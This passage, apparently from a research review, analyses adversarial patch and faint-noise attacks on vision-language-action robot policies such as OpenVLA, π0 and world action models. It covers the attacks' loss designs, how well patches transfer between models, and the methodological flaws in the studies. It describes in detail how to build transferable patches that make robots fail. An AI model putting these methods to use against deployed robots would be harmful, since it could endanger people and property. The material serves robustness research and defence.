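EDPA's patches generalise across scenes and instructions. Xu and colleagues optimised patches using images from the Spatial suite alone, then tested them on the other three suites. OpenVLA still failed every attempt. The failure rate for π0 over those three suites was 48.3%, compared with 51.5% for patches made with images from the matching suite. For OpenVLA-OFT, it was 55.1% compared with 73.2%. Xu and colleagues describe these results as comparable to those with full access. That is fair for OpenVLA and π0 but generous for OpenVLA-OFT, which failed noticeably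 less often when the patches were made with images from a different suite.

### Why the three policies can't be ranked

In the first table, OpenVLA, which uses discrete tokens, is at the bottom and π0, which uses flow matching, is at the top. Xu and colleagues suggest that this order comes from the cameras rather than these designs, because OpenVLA has one camera while the other two policies also have one on the wrist, which gives them additional visual information. Xu and colleagues also caution that the three policies differ in more than their cameras.

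OpenVLA-OFT descends from OpenVLA, so those two models come closest to a controlled comparison here, but their camera set-up, action head and amount of training also differ. π0 has a different ancestor and different robot data from both, and its encoder has no DINOv2 component. Any of these differences could account for part of the gaps between the models.

The camera explanation has another problem. Xu and colleagues put a patch in both views, so the wrist camera did not give the robot a clean picture. A second camera would then help only if the patch did less damage there, or if the policy could combine two damaged pictures into something usable. Patching one camera at a time would help separate these possibilities.

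Xu and colleagues also offer an explanation based on training data. Their patches resemble robot arms, though less clearly for π0 than for the other two models. They think π0's encoder depends less on what an arm looks like because its early training included more varied camera views. Their experiments do not test this against the camera explanation. Later reruns of EDPA on π0 and π0.5 give more direct evidence about the role of the action head.

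### Noise too faint to hide anything

A sticker corrupts the encoder's output and also covers part of the scene. ADVLA (Zhang et al., November 2025) largely avoids the second effect because its noise is too faint to hide anything. In each step, the attack moves every pixel up or down by one brightness level, whichever makes the frame's visual tokens less similar to those of the clean frame. In the main test, no pixel could change by more than 4 levels out of 255.

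Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of using the attention that one of OpenVLA's two encoders gives to each image square:

- The weighted version (AW) multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the attention that its square receives.
- The masked version (TKM) changes only the squares with the most attention. In the paper's illustration these are the top 10%, or about 25 squares.
- The selective-loss version (TKL) can change any pixel, but it calculates the loss only from the tokens of the squares with the most attention.

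They tested all of these on the four OpenVLA models for LIBERO, with 500 attempts per suite. The table shows average failure rates in percent. Without noise, the rate was 23.5%.

| Attack | 2 levels, 2 steps | 4 levels, 4 steps | 4 levels, 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 24.3 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| ADVLA, whole image | 39.2 | 90.7 | 100 |
| Weighted (AW) | 47.4 | 92.4 | 100 |
| Masked (TKM) | 39.1 | 91.4 | 100 |
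| Selective loss (TKL) | 38.2 | 87.5 | 99.6 |

Random noise of the same strength did almost nothing, so nearly all of the harm came from the optimisation. The attack is cleaner evidence than any sticker that a corrupted encoder output is enough to make OpenVLA fail, because the carrot and the bowl remain visible. The effect has a fairly sharp threshold, as the robot completed most tasks at a limit of 2 levels and almost none at 4. The first two columns change both the limit and the number of steps, so we can't separate their effects there, but in the last two columns extra steps alone raised the failure rate from about 91% to 100%.

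The masked version produced the paper's headline result, an attack success rate of nearly 100% while modifying less than 10% of the image squares. It matched the whole-image attack to within a point in every column. An unrotated EDPA sticker touches 16 to 25 squares, so the two attacks alter a similar number, but ADVLA chooses its squares again in each frame and changes each one far less.

Two details weaken the claims about attention. Zhang and colleagues did not run the masked attack on randomly chosen squares, so their results don't show that attention picks better squares than chance. Their algorithm, as written, also adds random starting noise to the whole frame, and the mask limits only the later updates. This would hardly affect the failure rates, since random noise is nearly harmless, but it would make the altered area larger than 10%.

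The result for the weighted version is also puzzling. Its update uses only the sign of the gradient, which doesn't change when the gradient is multiplied by a positive attention weight. The weighted attack should therefore be almost identical to the plain one, but at the lowest noise level it made the robot fail 47% of the time instead of 39%. The experiment presumably used something slightly different from the published formula.

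ADVLA has been shown to work only on OpenVLA, which also failed every attempt under EDPA. It is not known whether faint noise would work on OpenVLA-OFT or π0.

### How much of the harm is just covering the picture?

Four studies have run the random-patch control on OpenVLA with a patch covering about 5% of the image, and their results disagree. The table shows how many percentage points an unoptimised noise patch added to the failure rate.

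| Study | Position of the patch | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Not stated | 20.7 | 27.2 | 11.0 | 26.8 | 21.4 |
| Pang and colleagues | Random for each attempt | 13.2 | 20.8 | 17.2 | 27.9 | 19.8 |
| Fu and colleagues | Not stated | 10.8 | 10.6 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| Lu and colleagues | Fixed for each suite, clear of objects | 13.5 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 4.8 |

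The most likely explanation is the patch's position. Wang and colleagues worried that a randomly placed patch would make the robot fail just by hiding an object it needed, so they chose one position per suite and left the patch unrotated. For example, they put the patch's corner at pixel (120, 160) for Spatial and (5, 160) for Long. Lu and colleagues also chose positions in advance. Pang and colleagues instead drew a new position for each attempt and kept the patch there until the attempt ended. Some of those positions would have covered the bowl, the plate or the gripper.

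The other two studies fit this pattern, though less certainly. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their patches may occasionally cover important objects, and their control did about as much harm as the one with random positions. Fu and colleagues took their patch size from Wang and colleagues, and their control's results resemble those of the one with fixed positions, including the near-zero effect on the Goal suite. This suggests that they used similar positions, but they don't say so when describing their set-up.

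The type of noise is a less plausible explanation. Xu and colleagues drew their random patches from a bell curve, and Pang and colleagues drew theirs evenly from the full range of pixel values. But on OpenVLA a plain grey square did as much harm as noise in the tests by Pang and colleagues, which suggests that the policy mainly suffered from what the patch hid. Results for UniVLA point the same way. A noise patch in random positions lowered its success rate by 25.5 points in the study by Pang and colleagues, while the control by Fu and colleagues lowered it by 1.8 points. (The two groups used different versions of UniVLA, one trained on all four suites and the other on each suite separately, so this comparison isn't exact either.)

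A patch's position does not fully explain the damage, because some policies cope much better than others with a covered view. Pang and colleagues also put random patches in random positions on both of π0.5's cameras, and its success rate fell by only 2 points, from 96.6% to 94.6%. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the control lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 11.5 points and π0's by 4.8. Even a patch that hides no object can do harm. In the study by Lu and colleagues, one such patch lowered success on the Spatial suite by 13.5 points.

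Both ways of placing the patch are valid. Random positions are closer to what a careless or hurried attacker would achieve with a sticker, but the measured failure rate then includes failures caused by the sticker hiding objects. Fixed positions are better for finding out whether the optimised pattern itself disrupts perception, but they test only one spot per suite. Failure rates from the two protocols are not directly comparable, because covered objects may account for up to about 15 percentage points of the difference.

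Within a single study, comparison with a random patch can roughly separate the effect of the optimised pattern from that of covering part of the camera's view. In Xu and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA completed 53% of its tasks with a random patch in view and none with an EDPA patch. If every task that failed with the random patch also failed with the EDPA patch, the optimised pattern caused OpenVLA-OFT to fail about 59% of the tasks it could complete with a random patch in view, and π0 about 33%.

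## Does a patch made on one policy break others with the same encoder?

Unlike EDPA, which needs a new patch for each policy, UPA-RFAS (Universal Patch Attack via Robust Feature, Attention, and Semantics) aims for a single patch that also works on policies whose weights the attacker doesn't have. Lu and colleagues presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026. Their patches did great damage to policies closely related to the surrogate, the policy used to make the patch. They did very little to π0, which is related to the surrogate only in that both encoders derive from the same pretrained one.

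### How UPA-RFAS builds a patch

Lu and colleagues used two surrogates, a version of OpenVLA tuned on LIBERO's Long suite and the original OpenVLA-7B, which they paired with real-robot images from BridgeData V2. The patch is the usual 50 by 50 pixels, and they move, rotate and skew it at random during optimisation.

The basic aim is to change the visual tokens as much as possible, measured after the projector. The ℓ1 loss adds up the absolute changes, so changes of 3, −1 and 0 give a loss of 4. Lu and colleagues say that this term produces sparse, prominent shifts that don't depend on quirks of the surrogate. But while minimising an ℓ1 term tends to give sparse results, maximising it rewards spreading the change out. For example, a change of Euclidean length 5 has an ℓ1 size of 5 if it affects one number and about 7.1 if it is split equally between two.

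A contrastive loss then pushes each patched image's features away from those of its clean version. It uses the same InfoNCE formula as EDPA, with a temperature of 0.07. EDPA uses the formula to compare the tokens within an image, whereas Lu and colleagues define it over the samples in a batch, and their batches hold only two images. The ℓ1 loss mostly affects how far the features move, while the contrastive loss, which is built on cosine similarity, affects the direction.

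The "robust" in the name refers to an inner loop. Studies of image classifiers had found that adversarial images transfer better when they are made on a network that is somewhat resistant to attack, and Mei and colleagues saw something similar with FARE, the hardened version of CLIP. Hardening a whole VLA would take a lot of computation, so Lu and colleagues imitate the effect by altering the images. For each batch, the program spends eight steps finding faint noise, at most 2 brightness levels out of 255, that cancels as much of the patch's effect on the features as it can. It then keeps the noise fixed and spends 50 steps improving the patch. The paper describes the noise in one place as confined to the patch and in another as covering the whole image. Only the second description makes sense, because the patch replaces the pixels beneath it and would erase any noise there.

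The remaining two losses are specific to robot policies. Patch Attention Dominance uses the last two layers of the surrogate's language model. It picks the 30% of instruction tokens that attend most to the clean image and measures how the patch changes their attention to each image square. The loss rewards extra attention to the patch, penalises extra attention anywhere else, and requires the patch's gain to exceed the largest gain elsewhere by at least 0.1.

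Patch Semantic Misalignment averages the tokens that the patch covers. It pulls this average towards the vectors for common robot phrases, such as "put", "pick up" and "left", and pushes it away from the vector for the current instruction. The idea is that tokens that resemble these phrases will mislead any policy that relates images to words in a similar way.

### The linear-map argument

Lu and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect transfer. They assume that the victim's features are roughly a linear function of the surrogate's:

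f_victim(x) = f_surrogate(x) · A + e(x)

Here f is the vision encoder followed by the projector, A is a fixed matrix, and e(x) is the part that A does not capture. They also assume that adding the patch changes e by at most ε. Let Δz be the shift that the patch causes in the surrogate's features and Δg the shift in the victim's. The proof takes three steps.

1. Subtract the equation for the clean image from the equation for the patched one. This gives Δg = Δz · A + Δe, where Δe is the change in the leftover term.
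2. A sum of two vectors is at least as long as the first minus the length of the second. So ‖Δg‖ ≥ ‖Δz · A‖ − ‖Δe‖, and ‖Δe‖ is at most ε.
3. A matrix shrinks a vector by no more than its smallest singular value, σ_min(A). So ‖Δz · A‖ ≥ σ_min(A) · ‖Δz‖.

Together these give

‖Δg‖ ≥ σ_min(A) · ‖Δz‖ − ε

Suppose the patch shifts the surrogate's features by 10 and ε is 2. If σ_min is 0.3, the victim's features must shift by at least 3 − 2 = 1. If σ_min is 0.1, the formula gives 1 − 2 = −1, which guarantees nothing, since a shift can't be smaller than zero. The bound is positive only when σ_min is above 0.2. An attacker could try to compensate with a stronger patch that shifts the surrogate's features more, but this may also increase ε, because it takes the images further from those on which the two models agree.

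The proof is correct, so the argument depends on whether σ_min is large enough and ε small enough in real policies. As evidence, Lu and colleagues fitted a linear map from one policy's features to another's and found an R² of about 0.654, so the map accounts for about 65% of the variation in the second policy's features. They also used canonical correlation analysis, which finds pairs of directions, one in each feature space, that vary together. The strongest correlations were close to 1.

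These figures show that the two feature spaces share some directions, but they don't set a lower bound on σ_min. For example, a surrogate and a victim could have two features each, where the first is identical in both models and accounts for 65.4% of the victim's variation, and the second in one model is unrelated to the second in the other. The best linear map would then have an R² of 0.654 and the top canonical correlation would be exactly 1, as in the paper, but σ_min would be zero. A patch that shifts only the surrogate's second feature would have no effect on the victim.

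Canonical correlations also ignore scale. If a victim feature copies a surrogate feature at a hundredth of the size, the correlation is still 1, but a shift along that feature is a hundred times smaller in the victim. The paper's matrix is also square, so both models must have tokens of the same length. If the victim's tokens are shorter, any linear map sends some of the surrogate's directions to zero, and the guarantee no longer holds.

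Lu and colleagues don't name the policies behind the 0.654 or publish estimates of σ_min or ε. It matters a lot whether the figure compares two versions of OpenVLA or OpenVLA with π0. The 35% of variation that the map misses could also contain a large ε, particularly on patched images, where a map fitted to ordinary images may fit much worse.

Patches can still transfer when the guarantee fails, because the bound describes the worst possible direction and a patch only has to move the features in a direction that the two models share. The bound is strongest when the victim uses exactly the surrogate's encoder and projector. Then A is the identity matrix, σ_min is 1 and ε is 0, so the whole shift carries over. Robot training moves policies away from this case by different amounts, and only experiments can show how much of the effect survives.

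### Transfer from OpenVLA to its relatives and to π0

Lu and colleagues tested their patches on three kinds of victim in the LIBERO simulator, with 100 attempts per suite. The victims were OpenVLA-OFT-w (a single model tuned on all four suites), the separately tuned OpenVLA-OFT models, and π0. The table gives average success rates in percent. It includes the best result from the action-output attacks by Taowen Wang and colleagues, which Lu and colleagues ran on the same surrogates.

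| Victim | No patch | Best action-output patch, LIBERO surrogate | UPA-RFAS, LIBERO surrogate | Best action-output patch, real-data surrogate | UPA-RFAS, real-data surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT-w | 98.25 | 41.25 | 5.75 | 65.0 | 40.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.0 | 60.75 | 43.5 | 84.5 | 61.5 |
| π0 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 86.0 | 89.0 | 83.5 |

The paper labels the real-data patches "physical", but this refers only to the images and model used to make them.

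The patch from the LIBERO surrogate nearly disabled OFT-w. This result is close to the 0.5% success rate that UPA-RFAS left when Lu and colleagues used it on the surrogate's own family. The patch was much weaker against the separately tuned models, whose success rates averaged 43.5% but varied widely, with 66% on Spatial, 43% on Object, 62% on Goal and 3% on Long. The surrogate was also tuned on the Long suite, and several of the older action-output patches left the Long model with the same 3%. Two models tuned on the same suite from the same starting point seem to share weaknesses, regardless of the attack used.

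The drops for OFT are much larger than blocking part of the camera's view could explain. Lu and colleagues ran the random-patch control only on OpenVLA, but Xu and colleagues found that random patches lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 11.5 points. The weakest UPA-RFAS result on that model is a drop of 35.5 points. For π0, the drops of 6 and 8.5 points are not far from the 4.8 points that Xu and colleagues measured with random noise, so it's hard to say how much the optimised pattern added.

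The first two rows don't isolate the effect of a shared vision encoder, because OFT shares far more than that with its surrogates. All of these models descend from OpenVLA-7B, so they started with the same robot-trained encoder, projector and 7-billion-parameter language model. Any of these shared parts could explain the effect, and UPA-RFAS deliberately attacks the language model's attention too. π0 is the only victim here that has a pretrained SigLIP but not OpenVLA in its ancestry, and the patches barely affected it. Making patches on the public ancestor model, as Pang and colleagues do, leaves a different gap between surrogate and victim, because that model was never trained on robot data.

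Later results make the π0 row harder to interpret. Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, optimised UPA-RFAS patches only on LIBERO's Spatial suite and tested them on all four suites. Under attack, OpenVLA failed every attempt in every suite. With patches optimised on π0, π0 still succeeded on 53% of attempts on Spatial, 97% on Object, 85% on Goal and 70% on Long, compared with 85 to 95% without a patch. UPA-RFAS is therefore weak against π0 even when the patches are optimised on π0, at least on suites that the optimisation didn't use. Some of the weak transfer from OpenVLA may come from π0 being generally resistant to this attack, and some from the distance between the two encoders.

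The groups also disagree about what the patches do. Lu and colleagues think UADA's patches transfer badly because they look like a robot gripper, and say their own patch avoids mimicking objects. Wang, Li and Xu measured the visual tokens and found that UADA's patches produce tokens typical of a robot arm, as if a second arm had appeared in the scene, and that UPA-RFAS has a similar effect. The same simulated arm appears in every LIBERO task. If the patches work by imitating that arm, one patch might break several policies because they all learned to recognise the same robot, and a shared encoder would be only part of the reason. Fu and colleagues, who also optimise on one surrogate and test on unseen victims, built VLA-Hijack around the policy's view of its own arm.

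### Which parts of the attack do the work?

Lu and colleagues removed one component at a time and tested the real-data patch on the separately tuned OFT models. Higher task success rates mean a weaker attack.

| Version of the attack | OpenVLA-OFT success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete UPA-RFAS | 61.5 |
| Without the inner loop | 62.25 |
| Without the attention loss | 62.5 |
| Without the semantic loss | 63.5 |
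| Without the ℓ1 loss | 64.0 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 70.75 |
| Without either feature loss | 85.75 |

Each row summarises 400 attempts, so chance could easily produce differences of about three points, and the first four removals fall within that range. The two feature losses clearly matter, because without them the robot succeeded almost as often as Xu and colleagues found with a random patch. Most of the transfer therefore seems to come from disturbing the visual tokens, which EDPA also does. The new parts of UPA-RFAS add little that the experiment could detect.

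The table's results also fit the theory poorly. The proposition justifies enlarging the shift in the surrogate's features, which the ℓ1 loss does, but dropping that loss weakened the attack by only 2.5 points. The contrastive loss mattered more, and Lu and colleagues suggest that it steers the features in directions that different models share. That explanation is plausible, but the proposition doesn't cover it, because its lower bound uses the smallest singular value and so treats every direction as if it were the worst one.

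Surprisingly, the semantic loss sometimes weakened the patch. OFT's success rate was 63.5% under the patch Lu and colleagues made without this loss, but 71.25% when the loss used only action phrases and 75% when it used only direction words. A poor choice of phrases can apparently harm the attack more than a good choice helps it, which would be a problem for an attacker who can't test on the victim policy.

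The strength of the inner loop's noise had a modest effect. The best setting was 4 brightness levels, where the success rate was 58%, compared with 60.5 to 62.75% at 1, 2, 8 and 16. Size mattered far more:

| Patch area (% of image) | OpenVLA-OFT success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 79.75 |
| 5 | 61.5 |
| 7 | 39.0 |
| 10 | 20.75 |

Larger patches hide more of the scene, and the experiment has no random patches of matching sizes, so the table can't show how much of the trend comes from the pattern. Individual suites also don't follow the average closely. On Object, the success rate was 74% with a patch area of 5%, 78% at 7% and 6% at 10%.

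### Tests on real robots

Lu and colleagues also tried a patch on a physical robot, running three tasks that involved grasping, placing and manipulating objects three times each. The robot failed all nine runs, with the patch in different places. They describe the attack as a successful transfer to a black-box VLA but don't name the policy or report a random-patch control. Nine failures in nine runs are consistent with a true failure rate as low as about 72% (one-sided 95% confidence limit). The test suggests that a printed patch can work outside a simulator, but it gives little evidence of how often or on which models.

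Lu and colleagues expected transfer to real settings to be harder. Real images contain more clutter, noise and motion blur, and a real arm smooths its trajectory, which can reduce the effect of a few bad commands.

Wang, Li and Xu ran a larger test, though with the older UPA attack, which targets predicted movements. They told a WidowX arm controlled by OpenVLA to pick up a yellow duck and put it in a blue bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts without a patch and 5 of 20 with one. They, too, did not test a random patch, so the effect of merely adding an object to the scene is unknown.

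### Policies that keep the same public encoder

World action models, a newer type of policy, provide the cleanest test of a shared encoder. They learn to predict how the scene will change as well as how the robot should move, and their encoders often come from image or video generators. In *TAPDreamer*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked several of these models that reuse a public variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses images into a grid of numbers from which a decoder can reconstruct them.

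The attacker takes six frames from recordings of a single task and optimises a patch to increase the average absolute change in the encoder's output. The optimisation uses no world model, action head, correct actions or instructions. Within each simulator, the attacker then uses the same patch unchanged on every task and victim policy. The patch covers about 6.5% of the combined camera image and stays in the upper left corner of the external view. The second simulator, RoboTwin, has 50 tasks for two-armed robots.

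| Victim | Simulator | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | LIBERO | 97.65 | 81.45 | 0.00 |
| DreamWAM-uncond | LIBERO | 97.50 | 84.55 | 1.45 |
| DreamWAM-joint | LIBERO | 97.70 | 86.10 | 1.00 |
| FastWAM | RoboTwin | 90.86 | 79.20 | 0.00 |
| Motus | RoboTwin | 86.62 | 82.40 | 10.60 |

All figures are success rates in percent. The four policies differ in how they turn the encoder's output into movements, and three of them almost never succeeded. This is close to the ideal case of the linear-map argument, in which the victim uses the same encoder as the surrogate and receives the same distorted output.

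Measurements inside the encoder help explain why one patch works across so many scenes. Before a self-attention layer in the encoder, less than 1% of the patch's effect lay outside the area it covered. After the layer, about 71% did, compared with less than 1% for a random patch. The distant squares all shifted in nearly the same direction, which hardly depended on the picture. A template of the shift from twelve frames of the source task had a median cosine similarity of 0.98 to the shifts in frames from other tasks, compared with 0.72 for the random patch.

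Each patch worked only in the position it was optimised for. When Lu, Jiang and colleagues moved the finished patch to another corner of the image, FastWAM succeeded in 93.5 to 95% of attempts, about as often as with a random patch there. They could bring success down to zero in each corner by optimising a new patch for it. Someone sticking a patch on a table would therefore have to control exactly where it appears in the camera view. The attack also had a sharp size threshold. Increasing the patch from 3.35% to 3.96% of the input lowered FastWAM's success rate from 65.6% to 3.85%.

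The paper reports a test on a real robot, the small SO-101 arm, which was told to put a banana in a bowl and made 50 attempts per condition. FastWAM's success rate fell from 92% to zero, and the same patch lowered DreamWAM's from 80% to 20%. This is better evidence of transfer on a real robot than the nine UPA-RFAS attempts. But the paper's ethics statement says that all the experiments took place in simulators and altered the input images, so it isn't clear whether the team printed this patch or inserted it into the camera feed.

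### Can a patch transfer between different encoders?

Lu, Jiang and colleagues also tested patches in the other direction, from VLAs to FastWAM, which has a completely different encoder. They made UPA-RFAS and UADA patches with the original settings, at the same size as their own patch. These patches had little effect on FastWAM, whose success rate was 76.55% with UPA-RFAS and 75.85% with UADA, compared with 81.45% with a random patch.

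Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, found considerably more transfer with patches made on FastWAM. They rebuilt several attacks on it and tested the patches on four other policies, including OpenVLA-OFT and π0, whose encoders are unrelated to FastWAM's VAE. The patch is a virtual 25 cm square lying on the table under an object the robot has to move. The simulator draws it correctly from both cameras, and objects in front of it stay visible. Their own attack targets FastWAM's last layer before the action readout rather than the encoder's output. It changes the 32 internal vectors there from which FastWAM computes its next actions.

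| Victim | No patch | Random patch | Encoder-only patch (TAPDreamer) | UPA-RFAS | Liu and colleagues, RMS version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (surrogate) | 95.5 | 62.25 | 41.5 | 48.75 | 35.25 |
| LaWAM | 99.0 | 92.25 | 88.5 | 81.0 | 41.75 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 86.0 | 82.0 | 74.5 | 41.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25 | 87.5 | 84.75 | 66.25 | 49.25 |
| π0 | 93.0 | 76.25 | 74.5 | 49.0 | 24.25 |

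Success rates are averaged over LIBERO's four suites, with 400 attempts per figure. The encoder-only patch did no better than noise on OpenVLA-OFT and π0, which fits the idea that an attack on an encoder works only on policies that use that encoder. The patch was also much weaker on FastWAM than in the TAPDreamer paper, presumably because the square on the table moves around in the wrist camera's view and appears in perspective.

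The UPA-RFAS patch did transfer. It lowered π0's success rate by 27 points more than the random patch did, and OpenVLA-OFT's by 21 points more, but the difference on the surrogate was only 13.5 points. This is odd if the harm transfers through shared features, because the effect should then be strongest on the surrogate, which supplied the gradients. The pattern may simply confuse many kinds of image network.

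The patches by Liu and colleagues did the most damage on all five policies. They lowered π0's success rate to 24.25% without using π0's weights or even a related encoder, a much stronger result than the 83.5% that Lu and colleagues obtained with a patch made on OpenVLA. But Lu and colleagues chose positions that avoided the objects, and a patch's position matters a great deal. When Liu and colleagues moved the same patch to three places on the table unrelated to the task, π0 succeeded in 50 to 77% of attempts, and OpenVLA-OFT's success rate rose from 49.25% to between 75.25 and 86.25%.

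Another experiment suggests that these patches do local damage. In six tasks that require moving two objects, Liu and colleagues shifted the patch from under the first object to under the second. Across the five policies, the robot completed only 10 of 300 attempts with the RMS version, but in 87% of its failures it had handled the first object correctly. A patch that ruined the encoder's output for the whole scene should have stopped the robot earlier, unless the patch only came clearly into view once the wrist camera approached the second object. In many of these failures, the policy may have had fairly good information about the scene but failed to grasp the object on the patch.

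Patches transfer almost completely between policies whose encoders have the same weights, as with the world action models. Patches aimed at action-related vectors can also transfer to policies with different encoders if the patch is next to an object the robot has to handle.

### Smaller policies trained from demonstrations

Many robots use policies that are much smaller than VLAs and learn one task by imitating human demonstrations. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacks transfer among five such methods. All five use a ResNet-18, a small convolutional image network, but each policy trains its own copy along with its other weights, so the encoders have the same design but different weights.

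The attack adds faint noise to every pixel of both camera images rather than placing a patch in the scene. The noise changes each pixel by at most 16 of 256 brightness levels, and its pattern is the same in every frame. The program chooses the pattern to increase the surrogate's training loss, so it attacks the whole policy. The simulated tasks are lifting a cube (Lift), moving a soda can between bins (Can) and fitting a square nut onto a rod (Square).

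Noise optimised on Diffusion Policy, which produces actions by removing noise in steps, transferred best. The table gives the attacked policies' success rates in percent, with uniform random noise of the same strength as the control.

| Victim | Can, random noise | Can, optimised noise | Square, random noise | Square, optimised noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla behaviour cloning | 72 | 1 | 64 | 4 |
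| LSTM-GMM | 83 | 11 | 41 | 0 |
| VQ-BeT | 93 | 50 | 68 | 22 |
| Diffusion Policy, trained separately | 99 | 0 | 96 | 12 |

Vanilla behaviour cloning predicts actions directly, LSTM-GMM adds a memory of earlier frames, and VQ-BeT is a transformer that first picks from a set of learned action codes. Each figure in the first three rows is an average over 90 attempts, and each figure in the last row is an average over 60. A fifth method, implicit behaviour cloning, rarely succeeded on these two tasks even without an attack, so its results can't be used to judge transfer.

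Transfer in the other direction was uneven. Noise from vanilla behaviour cloning lowered Diffusion Policy's success rate to 31% on Can but only to 93% on Square. On the easy Lift task, noise from other methods barely affected most policies, though LSTM-GMM was unstable there and its success rate fell to 41% even with random noise.

Kalra and colleagues expected attacks to work best when the attacker knows the victim's training method, and they report that this was generally true, but their figures contain clear exceptions. On the Can task, noise made on another LSTM-GMM policy left the LSTM-GMM victim with a success rate of 48%, while noise made on Diffusion Policy left it with 11%. Which policy the attacker uses to make the noise can therefore matter more than how closely that policy resembles the victim.

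Shared weights can't explain the transfer, because none of these policies took its trained encoder from another. The policies did learn the same tasks with the same type of image network, and Kalra and colleagues leave open whether the cause is similar visual features, architectures, training losses or behaviour on the task.

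## Can an attacker use only the public pretrained model?

Most of the attackers in the previous section used a working robot policy as the surrogate. The attack on world action models needed only a public encoder, but the models it targeted use that encoder unchanged. In October 2026, Pang and colleagues tested a harder case. They optimised patches on Prismatic-7B, the public vision-language model from which OpenVLA and UniVLA were developed, and then used them against those two policies. Prismatic answers questions about pictures and does not control robots, so a patch that works on the policies must exploit something they still have in common with it.

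They expected this to work because robot datasets are far smaller and narrower than the data behind a vision-language model, so robot training might leave most of the visual representations intact. There is also evidence against this. *OpenVLA* trained two early policies with and without a frozen encoder, and the frozen versions succeeded much less often and sometimes moved unstably. In *VLM4VLA* (2026), which compares vision-language models as starting points for robot policies, freezing the encoder hurt all three models tested. The PaliGemma-based one lost the most, dropping 42 points on the Simpler benchmark. A good robot policy therefore seems to need an encoder that differs somewhat from the public one.

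Outside robotics, *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) studies an attacker who has a public video model and targets models that others have fine-tuned from it, without access to their data or tasks. *TransferBreaker* (2026) studies the same situation in speech recognition, where a company privately fine-tunes a public model. Training the private model on adversarial examples made with the public model protected it against attacks made the same way much better than standard adversarial training did. This suggests that a fine-tuned model can remain vulnerable in the same directions as the public model it came from.

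### Disrupting the visual tokens

Pang and colleagues wrote three objectives. The first, vision disruption, changes the visual tokens after the projector. They chose this point because the language model receives these tokens, and because the projector may weaken changes made earlier. Prismatic's projector also merges the SigLIP and DINOv2 vectors for each square, so one loss covers both encoders.

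With p for the clean tokens and p′ for the patched ones, as before, the attack minimises

L_vis = (1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(cos(pᵢ, p′ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(pᵢ, p′ⱼ)/τ) ] + 2 · (1/N) Σᵢ cos(pᵢ, p′ᵢ)

The first part, the relative term, is EDPA's contrastive loss with its sign reversed. The second part, the absolute term, is the average cosine similarity between each clean token and its patched version.

In the two-token example used for EDPA, the absolute term lets the attack keep making progress by moving the tokens further from their original positions, even after they have become impossible to tell apart. EDPA's contrastive loss was 0.693 whether both tokens collapsed onto the diagonal vector (0.707, 0.707) or onto its opposite, although the second change is much larger. At a temperature of 1, L_vis is 0.72 for the first collapse and −2.11 for the second. It is 1.69 if the patch changes nothing and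 −1.31 if the tokens swap places.

### Suppressing the evidence for an object

The second objective uses the logit lens, a method for interpreting a language model's internal vectors. In its last step, a language model multiplies a token's vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each word or word piece in the vocabulary. This gives each word a score, called a logit, and words with higher logits are more likely to come next. The logit lens does the same multiplication on a vector from an earlier layer. For a visual token, this gives the words that the model associates with the token's square of the image, such as "cat" or "bottle" in the examples from *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

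These words appear only after some processing. In an example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the tokens on a picture of a plate gave no informative words in the early layers, but gave "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onwards. Pang and colleagues similarly assume that evidence for an object has not yet formed at the projector, so they read the visual tokens after the thirteenth layer of Prismatic's language model.

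Before the attack, they prepare a few words for each training image: the object to handle, one of its attributes and its relation to something nearby. Prismatic itself proposes most of these, and a separate program filters them and uses CLIP and SigLIP to rank the rest. The attack then scores how well each visual token matches the words and averages the scores over the image. The weights in this average come from the clean image, so that the tokens with the strongest evidence, such as those on the bowl, count most. If S_clean and S_patched are the resulting averages, the loss is

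L_sem = softplus((S_patched − S_clean + 5)/0.5) + softplus((S_patched − S_target)/0.5)

The softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), is close to x when x is large and close to zero when x is very negative. S_target is the 10th percentile of the scores for clean images. The first term penalises scores less than 5 below the clean score, and the second penalises scores above the target. Suppose the clean score is 12 and the target is 8. If the patch lowers the score to 9, the terms are 4.02 and 2.13. If it lowers the score to 5, both are below 0.02, and lowering the score further barely reduces either term.

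In what Pang and colleagues call "instruction-grounded" suppression, the instruction only determines which words the attack looks for. Prismatic places the image tokens before the text, and each token can attend only to earlier ones, so the image tokens that the attack reads contain no information about the instruction, as they acknowledge in their appendix.

The logit lens is also an imperfect guide to what a visual token represents, because it was designed to predict the next word. *LatentLens* (2026) proposes a different way of reading visual tokens. For one token, its closest description was "couch", while the logit lens gave "so potato". A patch could therefore lower the scores for "bowl" without removing the information about the bowl that the policy uses.

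### Combining the two

The third objective optimises a single patch for both losses in two phases. For the first 300 steps, only the vision-disruption loss is active. After that, the program adds the semantic loss at half weight, but only while the average similarity between clean and patched tokens is below 0.45. Pang and colleagues found that the two losses call for largely unrelated pixel changes, and they used this schedule to keep the semantic loss from undoing the vision disruption.

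The schedule of the losses matters more than adding the semantic loss. On LIBERO's Spatial suite, OpenVLA succeeded in 39.0% of attempts with the full joint patch and 42.0% with vision disruption alone. Its success rate was 42.8% when the joint patch omitted the similarity condition. With both losses active from the start, it was 47.0%, so adding the semantic loss this way made the attack weaker than vision disruption alone.

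Each patch takes 14,000 updates, and each update averages the gradient over eight random placements. The only training images are the first frames of recorded demonstrations, with 500 for the Spatial suite.

### Results on OpenVLA and UniVLA

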